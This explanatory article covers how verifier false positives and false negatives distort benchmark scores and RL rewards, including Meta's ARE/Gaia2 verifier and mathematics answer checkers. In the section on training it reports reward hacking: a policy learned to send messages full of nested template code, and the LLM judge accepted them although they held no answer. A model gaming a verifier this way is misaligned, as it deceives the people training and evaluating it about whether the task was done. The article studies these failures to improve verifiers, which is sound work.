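# False positives and false negatives in verifiers: their effect on benchmark scores and reinforcement learning, and how verifiers are tested

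## What a verifier is and what its errors do to a score

A verifier is the program or model that decides whether an AI system's attempt at a task succeeded. Every automatic benchmark contains one: the system works through a few hundred tasks, the verifier accepts or rejects each attempt, and the share of accepted attempts becomes the system's score. Developers also train models on such verdicts, by rewarding the attempts that a verifier accepts. Three typical verifiers:

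- A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key.
- A test suite runs on a code repository after a model has patched it.
- A language model reads the record of what an agent did (an agent is a system that clicks, types and calls other programs to get something done) and decides whether the agent finished the task.

The usual name for a language model in this role is a judge.

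String matchers, test suites and judges all make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the example of a string-matching checker that rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". A test suite passes a broken patch if no test covers the broken part. Judges tend to accept unfinished work. In *OSReward* (2026), a comparison of judges for agents that operate a computer, two thirds of all judge errors were cases where the judge accepted an incomplete task as done.

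### The two errors and how to count them

A false positive is a wrong attempt that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct attempt that it rejects. Both definitions depend on a standard of correctness from outside the verifier, usually a careful human's opinion, that somebody has to choose. Gupta and Joshi point out that a right answer reached through faulty steps counts as a false positive if the designer cares about valid reasoning.

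Suppose people have checked 200 attempts by hand and set their labels beside the verifier's verdicts:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong attempts | 6 | 114 | 120 |
| Total | 78 | 122 | 200 |

Five quantities follow from the four inner counts.

- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts: 6/120, or 5%.
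- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct attempts that it rejects: 8/80, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of accepted attempts that are correct: 72/78, or 92%.
- Recall is the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts: 72/80, or 90%. It always equals 1 − FNR.
- Youden's index, J, is 1 − FPR − FNR, here 0.85.

J measures how well a verifier distinguishes correct attempts from wrong ones. A verifier with a J of 1 is perfect, while one with a J of 0 accepts wrong attempts as often as correct ones, so its verdicts carry no information (Rad, Filom and colleagues, *Rate or Fate?*, 2026). If J is below 0, the verifier accepts wrong attempts more often than correct ones.

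Precision is easy to misread because it depends on the system being tested as well as on the verifier. If the same verifier checks a much weaker system, one that solves 5% of its tasks, then 4.5% of all attempts are correct and accepted, while 4.75% are wrong and accepted. Precision drops from 92% to 49%, even though the verifier's error rates haven't changed. Raw error counts have the same problem. In *OSReward*, wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections three to one, but that ratio would change with the share of failed attempts in the collection.

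Plain accuracy (the share of verdicts that are right) can mislead too. A program that rejects everything judges 120 of the 200 attempts in the table correctly, so its accuracy is 60% even though its J is 0. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by the average of recall and 1 − FPR. This average equals (1 + J)/2, so it ranks judges exactly as J does. In 75.2% of 100,000 simulated scenarios with three judges and five models, it picked the judge that ranked the models best, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.

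### From verdicts to a score

Let p be the share of tasks that a system really solves and s the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. An accepted attempt is either a correct one that got through or a wrong one that the verifier missed, so

s = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR.

Collecting the terms in p gives a straight line:

s = FPR + J·p.

When J is positive, expected scores range from FPR for a system that solves nothing to 1 − FNR for a perfect system. With the rates in the table, the range is 5% to 90%, so a true gap of 10 points between two systems becomes an expected gap of 8.5 points in their scores.

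The ceiling matters most on benchmarks that systems have nearly solved. At these rates, a measured score of 88% corresponds to a true success rate of 97.6%. About four in five of the recorded failures are correct attempts that the verifier rejected, so most of the missing 12 points are verifier error rather than room for improvement.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw score is too high when a system's true accuracy is below FPR/(FPR + FNR) and too low when it is above. For a judge with an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 10%, this threshold is 75%, so most systems on a hard benchmark would score too high.

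Changing the verifier can change a score substantially. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language-model verifier had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%. If those rates held for a system that solves half the problems, it would score 45% with the checker and 59% with the language model.

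Anyone who knows the two error rates can undo the distortion by solving for p:

p = (s − FPR)/J.

For the table, this gives (0.39 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.40, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for judge scores.

Correcting a score this way requires measuring the error rates by labelling attempts by hand. In one case Lee and colleagues work through (FPR 30%, FNR 10%, raw score 30%), getting a confidence interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 labelled attempts, even with an unlimited supply of test tasks. Dividing by J also magnifies every inaccuracy. When J is 0.1, a one-point error in the raw score becomes a ten-point error in the corrected score.

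### How errors reverse a ranking

If two systems face the same FPR and the same FNR, and J is positive, the better system still gets the higher expected score, but verifier errors shrink the gap between them. If the rates differ between the systems, the worse system can get the higher expected score.

System A, shown in the table, solves 40% of its tasks and scores 39%. System B solves 35%. The verifier rejects 10% of B's correct attempts, the same rate as for A, but accepts 20% of B's wrong ones. B's score is 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.20 = 44.5%, which puts it 5.5 points ahead of A on the leaderboard even though it solves fewer tasks. B would still rank ahead of A with an FPR of 12%.

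A verifier can have different false-positive rates (FPRs) for different systems, because an FPR is an average over the wrong attempts a system makes, and systems fail in different ways. Suppose a judge accepts a quarter of unfinished attempts and rejects all other wrong ones. If a fifth of system A's wrong attempts are unfinished, the judge's FPR on A is 5%. If four fifths of system B's are unfinished, its FPR on B is 20%. Such errors are systematic, meaning they depend on the prompt or on some property of the attempt other than its correctness. Random errors depend only on whether the attempt is correct, so they would occur at the same rate for A and B.

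*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which an LLM judge reversed the ranking of two real models. The tasks were biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Graded against the answer key, Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 76.6% and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.8%, but the judge, Mistral Large, gave them 69.9% and 82.6%. The reversal came mostly from false negatives. On a separate set of labelled questions, the judge rejected 25.4% of Gemma's correct attempts and only 1.2% of Qwen's, while its false-positive rates were very high for both (65.2% and 60.5%). The judge saw each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed, which made its job unusually hard, so error rates this large are probably not typical. Smaller error rates can also reverse a ranking if they differ between the models.

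Correcting the scores made the comparison less accurate when the correction assumed that the judge had the same error rates on both models. Fiedler measured the judge's errors on Qwen's attempts and applied those rates to both models, as a team might do to save on labelling. Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points, but it was 12.7 points behind in the raw scores and 33.0 points behind in the corrected ones. Using each model's own error rates removed the confident mistake but left an interval for the difference from −63.5 to +52.8 points, because J for Gemma was only 0.09. A different estimator, which relies on each model's own hand-labelled sample when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

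Adding tasks to the benchmark does not correct these errors. It reduces the random variation around the expected scores, but those are 39% for A and 44.5% for B, which is the wrong order. B's lead is about 1.1 standard errors with 200 tasks each, which a careful reader would attribute to chance, but it grows to about 11 standard errors with 20,000 tasks, making the wrong ranking look certain.

*CyclicJudge* (2026) measures the same effect. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, a single judge's ranking flipped relative to a panel's at a rate between 0.49 and 0.51, however many extra answers the models generated. The panel's ranking is only a proxy for the true one, but the extra answers clearly did not reduce the single judge's bias.

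### The verdict as a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the verifier's verdict as a training signal. Gupta and Joshi trace the term to Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for training language models. The model being trained is called the policy, and each of its attempts is called a rollout. The policy produces a group of rollouts for every prompt, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make rollouts that received a 1 more likely and those that received a 0 less likely.

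Most of the experiments in this field use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. The score is the rollout's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean)/group standard deviation.

Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the effect is stronger when the advantage is larger in magnitude. When rewards are 0 or 1, a rollout's advantage depends only on whether the verifier accepts it and on a, the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives an advantage of √((1 − a)/a) for an accepted rollout and −√(a/(1 − a)) for a rejected one.

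Take eight rollouts, two of them correct, and a verifier that makes no mistake. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each correct rollout gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. (Some implementations divide by the sample standard deviation, the version that appears in the derivation in *SPPO* (2026), a paper on a related algorithm. They would get +1.62 and −0.54.)

If the verifier also accepts one wrong rollout, three of the eight have a reward of 1, and each of the three has an advantage of +1.29. This is a quarter less than the two correct rollouts had before. The wrong rollout's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, so training now reinforces it as strongly as the correct ones. The advantage of the five wrong rollouts that the verifier rejected drops to −0.77.

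If the verifier instead makes a false negative and rejects one of the two correct rollouts, the other's advantage rises to +2.65, and the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the wrong ones. The policy still learns from one correct rollout, but the update also pushes it mildly away from the other. If the verifier rejects both, all eight rewards are equal, so the group contributes no gradient and the policy learns nothing from that prompt in that step, right or wrong.

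False positives do the most harm in groups with no correct rollout. With an error-free verifier, the policy would learn nothing from such a group. A single false positive gives one wrong rollout an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, with no correct rollout to compete with it. This happens on prompts the policy cannot yet solve, so false positives affect the hardest training prompts most.

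A false positive in a benchmark adds one undeserved task to the system's total but doesn't change the system. Training changes the system in response to the verdict, and the changed system makes the next batch of attempts. If the errors are random, J determines how fast the policy learns and in which direction, as Rad and colleagues show. If they are systematic, rewarding them can make them more frequent. For example, if the reward comes from the earlier judge that accepts a quarter of all unfinished attempts and no other failures, training favours unfinished attempts over other failures. A policy that started out failing like system A can then end up failing like system B, and the FPR would climb from 5% towards 20% without any change to the judge. A false positive whose trigger the policy can learn to produce is called an exploitable false positive, and an FPR measured before training does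 little to reveal this risk.

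## Meta's ARE verifier, tested with altered reference solutions and exploited in training

Researchers at Meta found an exploitable false positive in their own verifier while training an agent on it. The verifier is part of Agents Research Environments (ARE), a platform for building simulated worlds in which agents carry out tasks. *ARE* (Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2025) describes how the verifier works, the researchers' tests of it, and the exploit.

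Meta released ARE in September 2025 together with Gaia2, a benchmark of 1,120 scenarios set on a simulated smartphone. People wrote 800 of the scenarios, and the other 320 are variants with added disturbances or with apps replaced by other agents. The phone has twelve apps, including email, a calendar and two messaging apps called Messages and Chats. An agent operates them through 101 tools, commands such as "send an email" or "search the contacts". The simulated clock keeps running while the agent thinks, and new messages can arrive during a task. The paper *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, reports results for more models but no new tests of the verifier.

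In one two-turn scenario, the user first asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from the user's mother. The agent messages her in Chats and tells the user it has done so. The user then asks the agent to pass the password on to the father as soon as it arrives. The mother replies by email instead, so the agent has to notice the email, find the password, send it to the father and report back to the user.

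### How the verifier reaches a verdict

Each scenario comes with a reference solution, called the oracle, which is the shortest series of write actions that solves the task. A write action, such as sending a message or deleting a contact, changes something on the phone, while a read action only looks something up. The verifier ignores read actions because many different searches can lead to the same result. In the password scenario, it checks only the four messages the agent sends, however often the agent looks through the inbox.

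The verifier compares the agent's write actions with the oracle in five steps:

1. It counts how often the agent used each write tool. If any count differs from the oracle's, the attempt fails immediately.
2. It sorts the oracle actions so that each one comes after the actions it depends on, then looks for a matching agent action for each.
3. It compares the details of the two actions. Identifiers, such as the number of the email that the agent is replying to, have to be exactly the same. For free text, such as the body of a message, a judge decides whether the two versions are equivalent.
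4. It checks that everything the oracle action depends on has already found a match earlier in the agent's run. If A and B both depend on C, the agent can do C, A, B or C, B, A, but it fails if it does A before C.
5. If the oracle action has a set delay of more than one second, the verifier checks the timing. The agent has to act between 5 seconds before and 25 seconds after the expected moment, counted from the event that the action depends on.

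An attempt passes only if the verifier matches every oracle action to a different agent action. The counts of write actions must also agree, so the agent can't take any extra ones. For example, an agent that completes the task but also deletes a few contacts fails. In scenarios with several turns, the verifier runs at the end of each turn, and a failure ends the run.

The judge in step 3 is a language model, Llama 3.3 70B by default. It receives the user's task, the two texts and guidelines for the tool. Meta's *Judge System for Scenario Validation*, the documentation of the public code, lists separate judge checks for content, tone, signatures and leftover placeholders such as "Your Name". A text must pass all the checks set for its tool. If the agent's text is identical to the oracle's, the program accepts it without calling the language model.

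Many other agent benchmarks compare only the final state of the environment with the correct one. Andrews and colleagues prefer to compare actions because the final state may not show mistakes the agent made earlier. An agent that misplaces a calendar event and then corrects it leaves the same calendar as one that gets it right the first time, but the user may care about the difference, especially when a mistake could do harm. They also found that people can read and write lists of actions more easily than lists of database changes.

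### Testing the verifier with altered solutions

Andrews and colleagues first ran perturbation tests on the verifier. They took an oracle trajectory (the reference solution as a sequence of actions), altered it in a way they knew would keep it valid or make it invalid, and submitted it to the verifier. Since the alteration determines the correct verdict, nobody has to label the attempt.

The table below shows hypothetical tests of this kind for the password scenario, since neither paper lists the alterations used. It assumes that the user also wants the password sent to a brother, because the original scenario has no two actions whose order could be swapped.

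| Alteration | Correct verdict | Check responsible |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accept | All steps, but without calling the judge |
| The request to the mother is reworded with the same meaning | Accept | Judge |
| The agent searches the inbox three more times | Accept | None, because read actions don't count |
| The messages to the father and the brother swap places | Accept | Dependency order |
| The password goes to an uncle instead of the father | Reject | Exact check on the recipient |
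| The message to the father has one wrong character in the password | Reject | Judge |
| The message to the father is missing | Reject | Tool count |
| The father gets the same message twice | Reject | Tool count |
| The message to the father comes before the mother's email | Reject | Dependency order |
| The message to the father comes 60 seconds after the mother's email | Reject | Timing |

The annotators, who wrote the scenarios, gave actions that should happen "immediately" a delay of 2 seconds, so in the timing case a message to the father would count as on time until 27 seconds after the mother's email.

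These tests are useful during development because they are fast and a wrong verdict usually shows which part is faulty. For example, if the verifier accepts the password with a wrong character, the judge's instructions need work. It is also easy to make many tests, since altering each of 100 scenarios in ten ways gives 1,000. Outsiders can build their own because the public validation part of Gaia2 includes the oracle actions, according to Meta's *gaia2 evaluation* guide.

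Even a large number of tests can leave the judge almost untested. The unaltered reference solution never reaches it, because identical text passes automatically. A solution with a missing or repeated message doesn't reach it either, because the verifier compares the number of tool calls first and stops if they differ. Only alterations that change the text and leave the list of actions intact reveal much about the judge, whose errors are the least predictable in the verifier.

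Andrews and colleagues note that their tests cover only behaviour that somebody anticipated, and that the altered trajectories may not resemble what a real agent would do. Every failure in the table is an otherwise perfect solution with a single flaw. A real agent that fails might message the wrong person, notice the mistake, apologise and then run out of time.

Both limits mean the results of perturbation tests are not error rates in the usual sense. The tests cover the wrong attempts a designer thought of rather than those a system makes. A verifier could pass all ten tests in the table and still accept a third of an agent's real failures, if the tests didn't cover failures of that kind. The researchers published no pass rates for their perturbation tests and measured accuracy with a different method.

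### Results on 450 hand-labelled trajectories

For that measurement, the researchers collected 450 trajectories from agents based on various models running Gaia2 scenarios, and labelled each by hand as a success or a failure. They then compared the labels with the verdicts of the ARE verifier and of a judge model used alone, which received all the agent's actions and all the criteria in a single prompt. Both used Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers also ran the ARE verifier with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge.

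The first three columns of figures below come from Andrews and colleagues. The last two are calculated from those three and are approximate, because the published figures have only two decimals.

| Verifier | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall | Derived FPR | Derived score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 33% | 48% |
| ARE with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.5% | 30% |
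| ARE with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.8% | 28% |
| ARE with Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.8% | 28% |

The derivation starts with the unknown share of trajectories that were real successes, t. The judge alone had a recall of 0.83, so its false negatives made up 0.17t of all trajectories. With a precision of 0.53, it made 0.47/0.53 false positives for every correct attempt that it accepted, which comes to 0.83t × 0.47/0.53, or 0.74t. Together the two kinds of error must equal the 28% of verdicts that disagreed with the labels:

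0.17t + 0.74t = 0.28, so t ≈ 0.31.

About 31% of the 450 trajectories, or roughly 139, were therefore successes, and 311 were failures. The judge alone accepted about 102 of the failures, an FPR of 33%. Its verdicts would have put the success rate at 48%, 17 points too high. The ARE verifier accepted only one or two of the failures, and its verdicts would have put the success rate at 30%, very close to the true rate.

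For systems that rarely succeed, the judge alone would be much further off. Its J is about 0.50, so the expected score is 0.33 + 0.50p. If the error rates were the same for both systems, one that solves 5% of its tasks would score about 35%, and one that solves 42% about 54%. These success rates are realistic for Gaia2, where the 2025 results were 4.4% for Llama 3.3 70B and 42.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting.

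The two verifiers used the same language model, so the improvement came from how the ARE verifier divides the work. Ordinary code checks the counts, order and identifiers, and the model only has to compare a short text with the reference. This is much easier than doing the task. Llama 3.3 70B is good enough at the comparison, even though it fails more than nine in ten Gaia2 scenarios as an agent. The researchers didn't remove the checks one at a time, so it's unclear how much each contributes.

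Replacing the judge model mainly affected false negatives. The verifier rejected 11% of correct attempts with Gemini or Claude, compared with 5% with Llama, even though each of the two either did far better than Llama as an agent or came from a stronger family. This is probably because the researchers had written and adjusted the judge's instructions using Llama, then reused them unchanged for the other two. A judge's error rates depend on both the model and its instructions, so anyone who upgrades the model has to measure them again.

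The 0.5% figure is uncertain because it rests on one or two errors among 311 failures, and a 95% confidence interval for two errors reaches about 2.3%. For a system that solves 5% of its tasks, an FPR of 0.5% adds about half a point to the score, but 2.3% would add more than two points. The rates could also differ between systems and distort a ranking, but neither paper breaks the errors down by model or type of scenario. Nor does either paper state whether the researchers used the same 450 trajectories to adjust the judge's instructions. If they did, the verifier would look better on these trajectories than on new ones.

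Andrews and colleagues describe the labels as the "expected verifier outcome", so a label could record either whether the agent did what the user wanted or whether the attempt satisfied the verifier's rules. If an agent did what the user wanted in a way the rules forbid, an annotator who applied the rules would label the attempt a failure, and the verifier's rejection would count as correct. The 5% figure for wrong rejections would then leave out some of the errors that matter to a user.

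### The exploit in training

Andrews and colleagues also used the verifier as the reward in early reinforcement learning experiments. The policy learned to exploit it in search scenarios, where the user asks a question about the phone's contents, such as which city most of their friends live in. The agent can read any amount of data, but the oracle contains only one write action, the message that gives the user the answer.

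In such a scenario, any agent that sends exactly one message to the user passes the tool count, and a single action can't be in the wrong order. The verdict therefore depends almost entirely on whether the judge considers the message equivalent to the reference answer. The structure that made the verifier much more accurate than a judge alone offers little protection here.

The policy learned to fill its messages with text that looked like increasingly complex code. In the published example, the agent had to find the contact with whom the user had the most scheduled events. Its message began with an ordinary sentence announcing the result, but in place of the name it had a long run of nested template commands, which a program would normally replace with real data before anyone reads the text. The judge accepted the message even though it contained no answer. The researchers attribute this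 to the code overwhelming the judge, but they report no experiment that tests this explanation.

This trick is probably easier for a policy to learn than answering correctly, because the same kind of template code can work on every prompt, while each prompt needs a different answer. Like other false positives under GRPO, it also has the most influence on prompts that the policy can't solve, and search scenarios include many of these. Llama 3.3 70B scores 11.5% on them. If a policy at that level made eight attempts per prompt, on average at least 38% of prompts would produce no correct attempt. Andrews and colleagues don't name the policy or the training algorithm, so this calculation is only an illustration.

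The researchers stopped the exploit by adding another judge check, which looks at a message's style without regard to the task. They report that it prevented further exploitation in follow-up experiments. Meta's documentation includes a similar "sanity" check among the checks for free text. Since a message has to pass every check, an additional one can only turn acceptances into rejections. It can remove false positives, but it may also reject some correct messages, and the papers don't report how many.

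Andrews and colleagues also give no learning curves, so readers can't tell how quickly the exploit spread during training or how often the policy used it. They cite the episode as an example of how verifier errors can lead to "collapsed trainings", but they don't report measurements of the true reward. It may have fallen, or it may only have stopped rising while the training reward kept climbing. They also don't say how long the follow-up runs lasted. A policy that trains for longer has more chances to find a way around the new check, which also relies on a language model.

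Neither of the researchers' tests was suited to finding this weakness in advance. A perturbation test would have caught it only if somebody had thought of replacing the answer with template code. The 450 labelled trajectories came from agents running on the benchmark, and an agent that the judge has never rewarded has no particular reason to write such messages. The judge could therefore have a very low FPR on these trajectories and still accept nearly every message of one unusual kind. A designer can now add this trick to the perturbation tests, but that wouldn't guard against new ones. Policies have exploited other judges during training too.

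The episode also fits poorly with one of the researchers' conclusions, that judges with a list of criteria work well for read-only tasks but scale poorly to tasks with many write actions, which they consider prone to exploitation. The one exploit they describe occurred in search, the category with the fewest write actions. For this verifier, the amount of checking done without the judge may predict the risk better than the number of write actions does. In a scenario with nine write actions, the policy must get nine sets of details right, and template code won't produce the correct email number.

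For future versions, Andrews and colleagues suggest giving the verifier better tools or more computing power than the agent. They also consider other kinds of reward, such as numerical scores or human preferences. A stronger judge would probably have recognised an empty message, but the same training would then reinforce any behaviour that exploited the stronger judge's weaknesses.

### Correct attempts that the verifier rejects

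The ARE verifier also produces false negatives by design. It assumes that only one set of write actions solves each scenario, so it rejects an equivalent action taken through a different app. Andrews and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends a message in Messages when the oracle uses Chats.

This can easily happen in the password scenario. The user asks the agent to get the password from the mother but doesn't mention an app. If the oracle contains a message in Chats, an agent that sends the same words to the same person in Messages fails the tool-count check before the judge evaluates the text. Most users would consider the request carried out. The verifier stops at the first failed turn, so the agent also can't go on to forward the password.

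Meta tries to prevent such cases when the scenarios are written. One annotator writes the task and its oracle. Two more then solve the task without seeing the earlier solutions, and can clarify the wording if it is ambiguous. A fourth checks that the three solutions agree. The researchers also looked for scenarios that no model ever solved, which can be a sign of a badly specified task, and found several broken ones.

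This procedure should remove most tasks with an obvious choice between two routes. It's less effective when all three annotators share a habit. If they all use Chats, their solutions agree and the scenario passes, even though Messages would have worked equally well. A scenario also wouldn't have a success rate of zero if some models solved it and others failed because of the app they chose.

Perturbation tests can't settle this, because the test's designer has to decide which verdict is correct. A designer who replaces Chats with Messages in the oracle could label the result valid, because the mother gets the request, or invalid, because the rules call for a unique solution. The verifier fails the test under the first label and passes under the second.

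These false negatives are systematic, since they depend on the agent's choice of app. On the benchmark, they lower the score of a system that tends to use Messages relative to an equally capable one that tends to use Chats. In training, their main harm would be to leave some good attempts unrewarded, though they would also push a policy towards the apps the annotators chose. This is a much smaller problem than rewarding empty messages, because the policy still has to complete the task to get any reward.

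Other strict rules are easier to defend. An agent that creates a calendar event in the wrong place and then moves it fails because it has used extra write actions. A check of the final state would have accepted the attempt, but Andrews and colleagues deliberately chose to count the extra actions as errors. Extra messages to the user rarely do harm, and Meta's software has an optional setting that allows them.

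The timing rule has a large effect on some scores. In Gaia2's time scenarios, GPT-5 with its highest reasoning setting scored 0.0%. When the researchers changed the simulation so that every action took one second, however long the model thought, the score rose to 34.4%. Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. The original rejections were correct by the benchmark's standard, because acting on time is part of these tasks. But GPT-5's score of zero would be a misleading measure of its planning, since many of its failures came from slow thinking rather than wrong actions.

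The exact width of the time window can also affect the verdict. The example settings in Meta's documentation allow an action to come 20 seconds late, whereas the papers give 25, so an action that comes 22 seconds late fails the timing check under the documentation's settings and passes it under the papers'. For reproducible results, Meta recommends the default configuration with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge.

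### A later complaint about Gaia2 scores

A GitHub user, tshu-w, in *[BENCHMARK BUG] Gaia2*, reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored far lower than in Meta's paper. It scored 28.3% instead of 57.7% on search scenarios, 9.8% instead of 39.2% on execution scenarios (which require long series of write actions), and 0.0% instead of 18.1% on scenarios with ambiguous requests. The user asked Meta for the exact commands and settings behind the published results.

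The judge is one possible cause. The user listed the default judge, Llama 3.3 70B, on the form, but the command in the report sets Gemini itself as the judge. In Meta's test on labelled trajectories, switching from Llama to Gemini lowered recall from 0.95 to 0.89. A drop of that size would reduce a search score of 57.7% to about 54%, explaining fewer than 4 of the 29 missing points. The rest would have to come from the agent's side of the setup or from a judge that performed much worse than in Meta's test, and the report doesn't contain enough information to tell which.

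An independent check would require running the verifier on newly labelled trajectories. MASEval, a separate evaluation library, implements Gaia2 with the same verifier code, but its developers warn that they have not yet validated their results against the original.

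## Mathematics answer checkers that reject correct answers

Rule-based checkers, which are ordinary programs that compare a model's final answer with an answer key, make many mistakes on mathematics, and nearly all of them are false negatives. In measurements that Gupta and Joshi cite, such checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 but an average recall of only 0.86 to 0.93. They make these mistakes even though mathematics should be easier to verify than tasks on a phone, since most benchmark problems have one correct answer and the checker only has to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing.

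### How a checker compares two answers

A typical checker works in three steps:

1. It extracts the final answer from the response. Prompts usually tell the model to put the answer in a box, a command in LaTeX (the code in which mathematicians typeset formulas). If the box is missing, the checker may find nothing or pick up an intermediate result.
2. It normalises the answer and the reference, for example by deleting spaces and replacing different LaTeX commands for a fraction with a single one.
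3. It tests whether the two are equivalent. The simplest test compares them character by character. Better checkers also compare numerical values within a tolerance, or use an algebra program to see whether the expressions are equal.

Each step can fail. Changing only the extraction method can move scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. A checker that compares only characters rejects 12/36 when the key has 1/3, and 0.5 when the key has 1/2. A numerical comparison accepts both if the program can read the fractions.

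Sometimes the correct verdict depends on the question. If a problem asks for a fraction in lowest terms, 12/36 is wrong. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which differ in an exact calculation but may count as the same in an applied problem. A checker that is given only the answer and the key can't tell these cases apart.

### Xin's audit with certified rewrites

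In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four checkers without having anyone label answers, using a perturbation test like Meta's altered oracle trajectories. Xin rewrote a reference answer without changing its meaning and submitted the result as if a model had written it. A full stop after a fraction doesn't change its value, so a checker that accepts "1/2" but rejects "1/2." has produced a false negative. Rewrites that change the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number, reveal false positives if the checker accepts them.

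The audit started from 4,990 reference answers. Of these, 2,990 came from existing datasets, and Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals make up only 0.1% of real answers. Applying 43 transformations in 14 groups produced 307,420 verdicts, or 76,855 per checker. The four checkers were:

- mv-latex, which is Hugging Face's Math-Verify library set to read LaTeX.
- mv-expr, the same library set to read plain expressions.
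- strip-string, a text normaliser from the DeepSeekMath code.
- sympy-cascade, which tries an exact text match, then a numerical comparison, then the algebra program SymPy.

Nobody has settled whether a checker should accept an answer that still has its box, a unit or the words "The answer is" attached. To avoid counting a design choice as a defect, Xin reported the verdicts on such rewrites but didn't score them. These verdicts varied widely between checkers. Strip-string accepted none of the boxed answers and mv-latex accepted 75.1%, while acceptance of scientific notation ranged from 0% to 100%. Xin also scored each checker only on the forms it is claimed to handle. Deciding which forms those are takes some judgement, so Xin published the list for others to dispute.

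The first column of figures below is Xin's result for rewrites that preserve meaning. The other two are calculated from the paper's counts and rates, and include forms that a checker doesn't claim to handle.

| Checker | Accepted, claimed forms only | Accepted, all 31,266 rewrites | Accepted, without the spacing and punctuation group |
|---|---|---|---|
| strip-string | 95.2% | 87% | 78% |
| sympy-cascade | 87.3% | 87% | 79% |
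| mv-latex | 79.9% | 80% | 97% |
| mv-expr | 53.8% | 42% | 33% |

Xin describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a difference on identical inputs, but the inputs were not quite identical. The score for strip-string leaves out 2,696 sets and unreduced fractions, all of which strip-string rejected. When all the checkers are scored on the same 31,266 rewrites, strip-string does no better than sympy-cascade, and the range is 42% to 87%. The checkers still differ greatly, but their ranking depends on which forms of answer are counted.

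A checker's result also depends on how many rewrites of each type the test contains. Spacing and punctuation account for 93.0% of mv-latex's false negatives, and Xin concludes that the main problem is careless text handling rather than difficult mathematics. But half of all the rewrites are of this type. mv-latex rejects 37.2% of them, almost the same as the 37.5% it rejects for sets, of which the test has only 634. Without the spacing and punctuation rewrites, mv-latex moves from third place to first. The fault should be easy to repair, but its effect on a benchmark depends on how often models end an answer with a full stop or a line break, which Xin didn't measure.

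The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. At least 46% of those disagreements involve forms that mv-expr isn't meant to handle, so much of the 49.9% comes from using the wrong setting. This mistake is also a risk in practice, because papers rarely state how they configured their checker.

When correct answers were converted between fractions and decimals, such as 1/2 and 0.5, strip-string rejected 25.4% and mv-expr rejected 19.1%. Both rejected all 2,062 unreduced fractions, such as 12/36 for 1/3, while mv-latex accepted all of them and sympy-cascade returned no verdict on any.

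Xin counts such failures separately from rejections. Sympy-cascade returned a verdict on 87.3% of the meaning-preserving rewrites, and every verdict was correct. The distinction helps a developer, who has to fix how the program reads the input rather than how it tests equivalence. But if the training code gives a reward of 0 whenever the checker crashes, a crash would have the same effect on the policy as a rejection.

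### Wrong answers accepted from 10,000 upwards

The audit also found a false positive in sympy-cascade. Its numerical comparison accepts any answer within 0.01% of the reference, so the permitted error grows with the number:

| Reference | Submitted answer | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 1% | Reject |
| 5,000 | 5,001 | 0.02% | Reject |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.01% | Accept |
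| 1,000,000 | 1,000,050 | 0.005% | Accept |

An answer that is off by one from the reference n has a relative error of 1/n, which falls to 0.01% when n reaches 10,000. In Xin's results, the checker switched at exactly this point, rejecting all 1,081 off-by-one answers to references below 10,000 and accepting all 206 to references of 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

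The overall FPR on these tests was 16.0%, but this depends mostly on how many large reference answers Xin included. The rate would be zero on a set with only small answers and 100% on a set with only large ones, so the average from one problem set wouldn't predict this checker's error rate on another.

The tolerance is useful because it allows for rounding. If a model writes 600/7 as 85.71, the error is only 0.005%, and most people would accept the answer. Requiring an exact match whenever the reference is a whole number would remove the off-by-one errors and keep this allowance.

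In training, this false positive is probably much less dangerous than the template code that fooled Meta's judge. It is systematic, but a policy benefits only if its answer is within 0.01% of the correct one, which usually means solving most of the problem. The policy would probably be rewarded for small counting mistakes. Xin ran no training experiments, so this is untested.

### False negatives in real attempts

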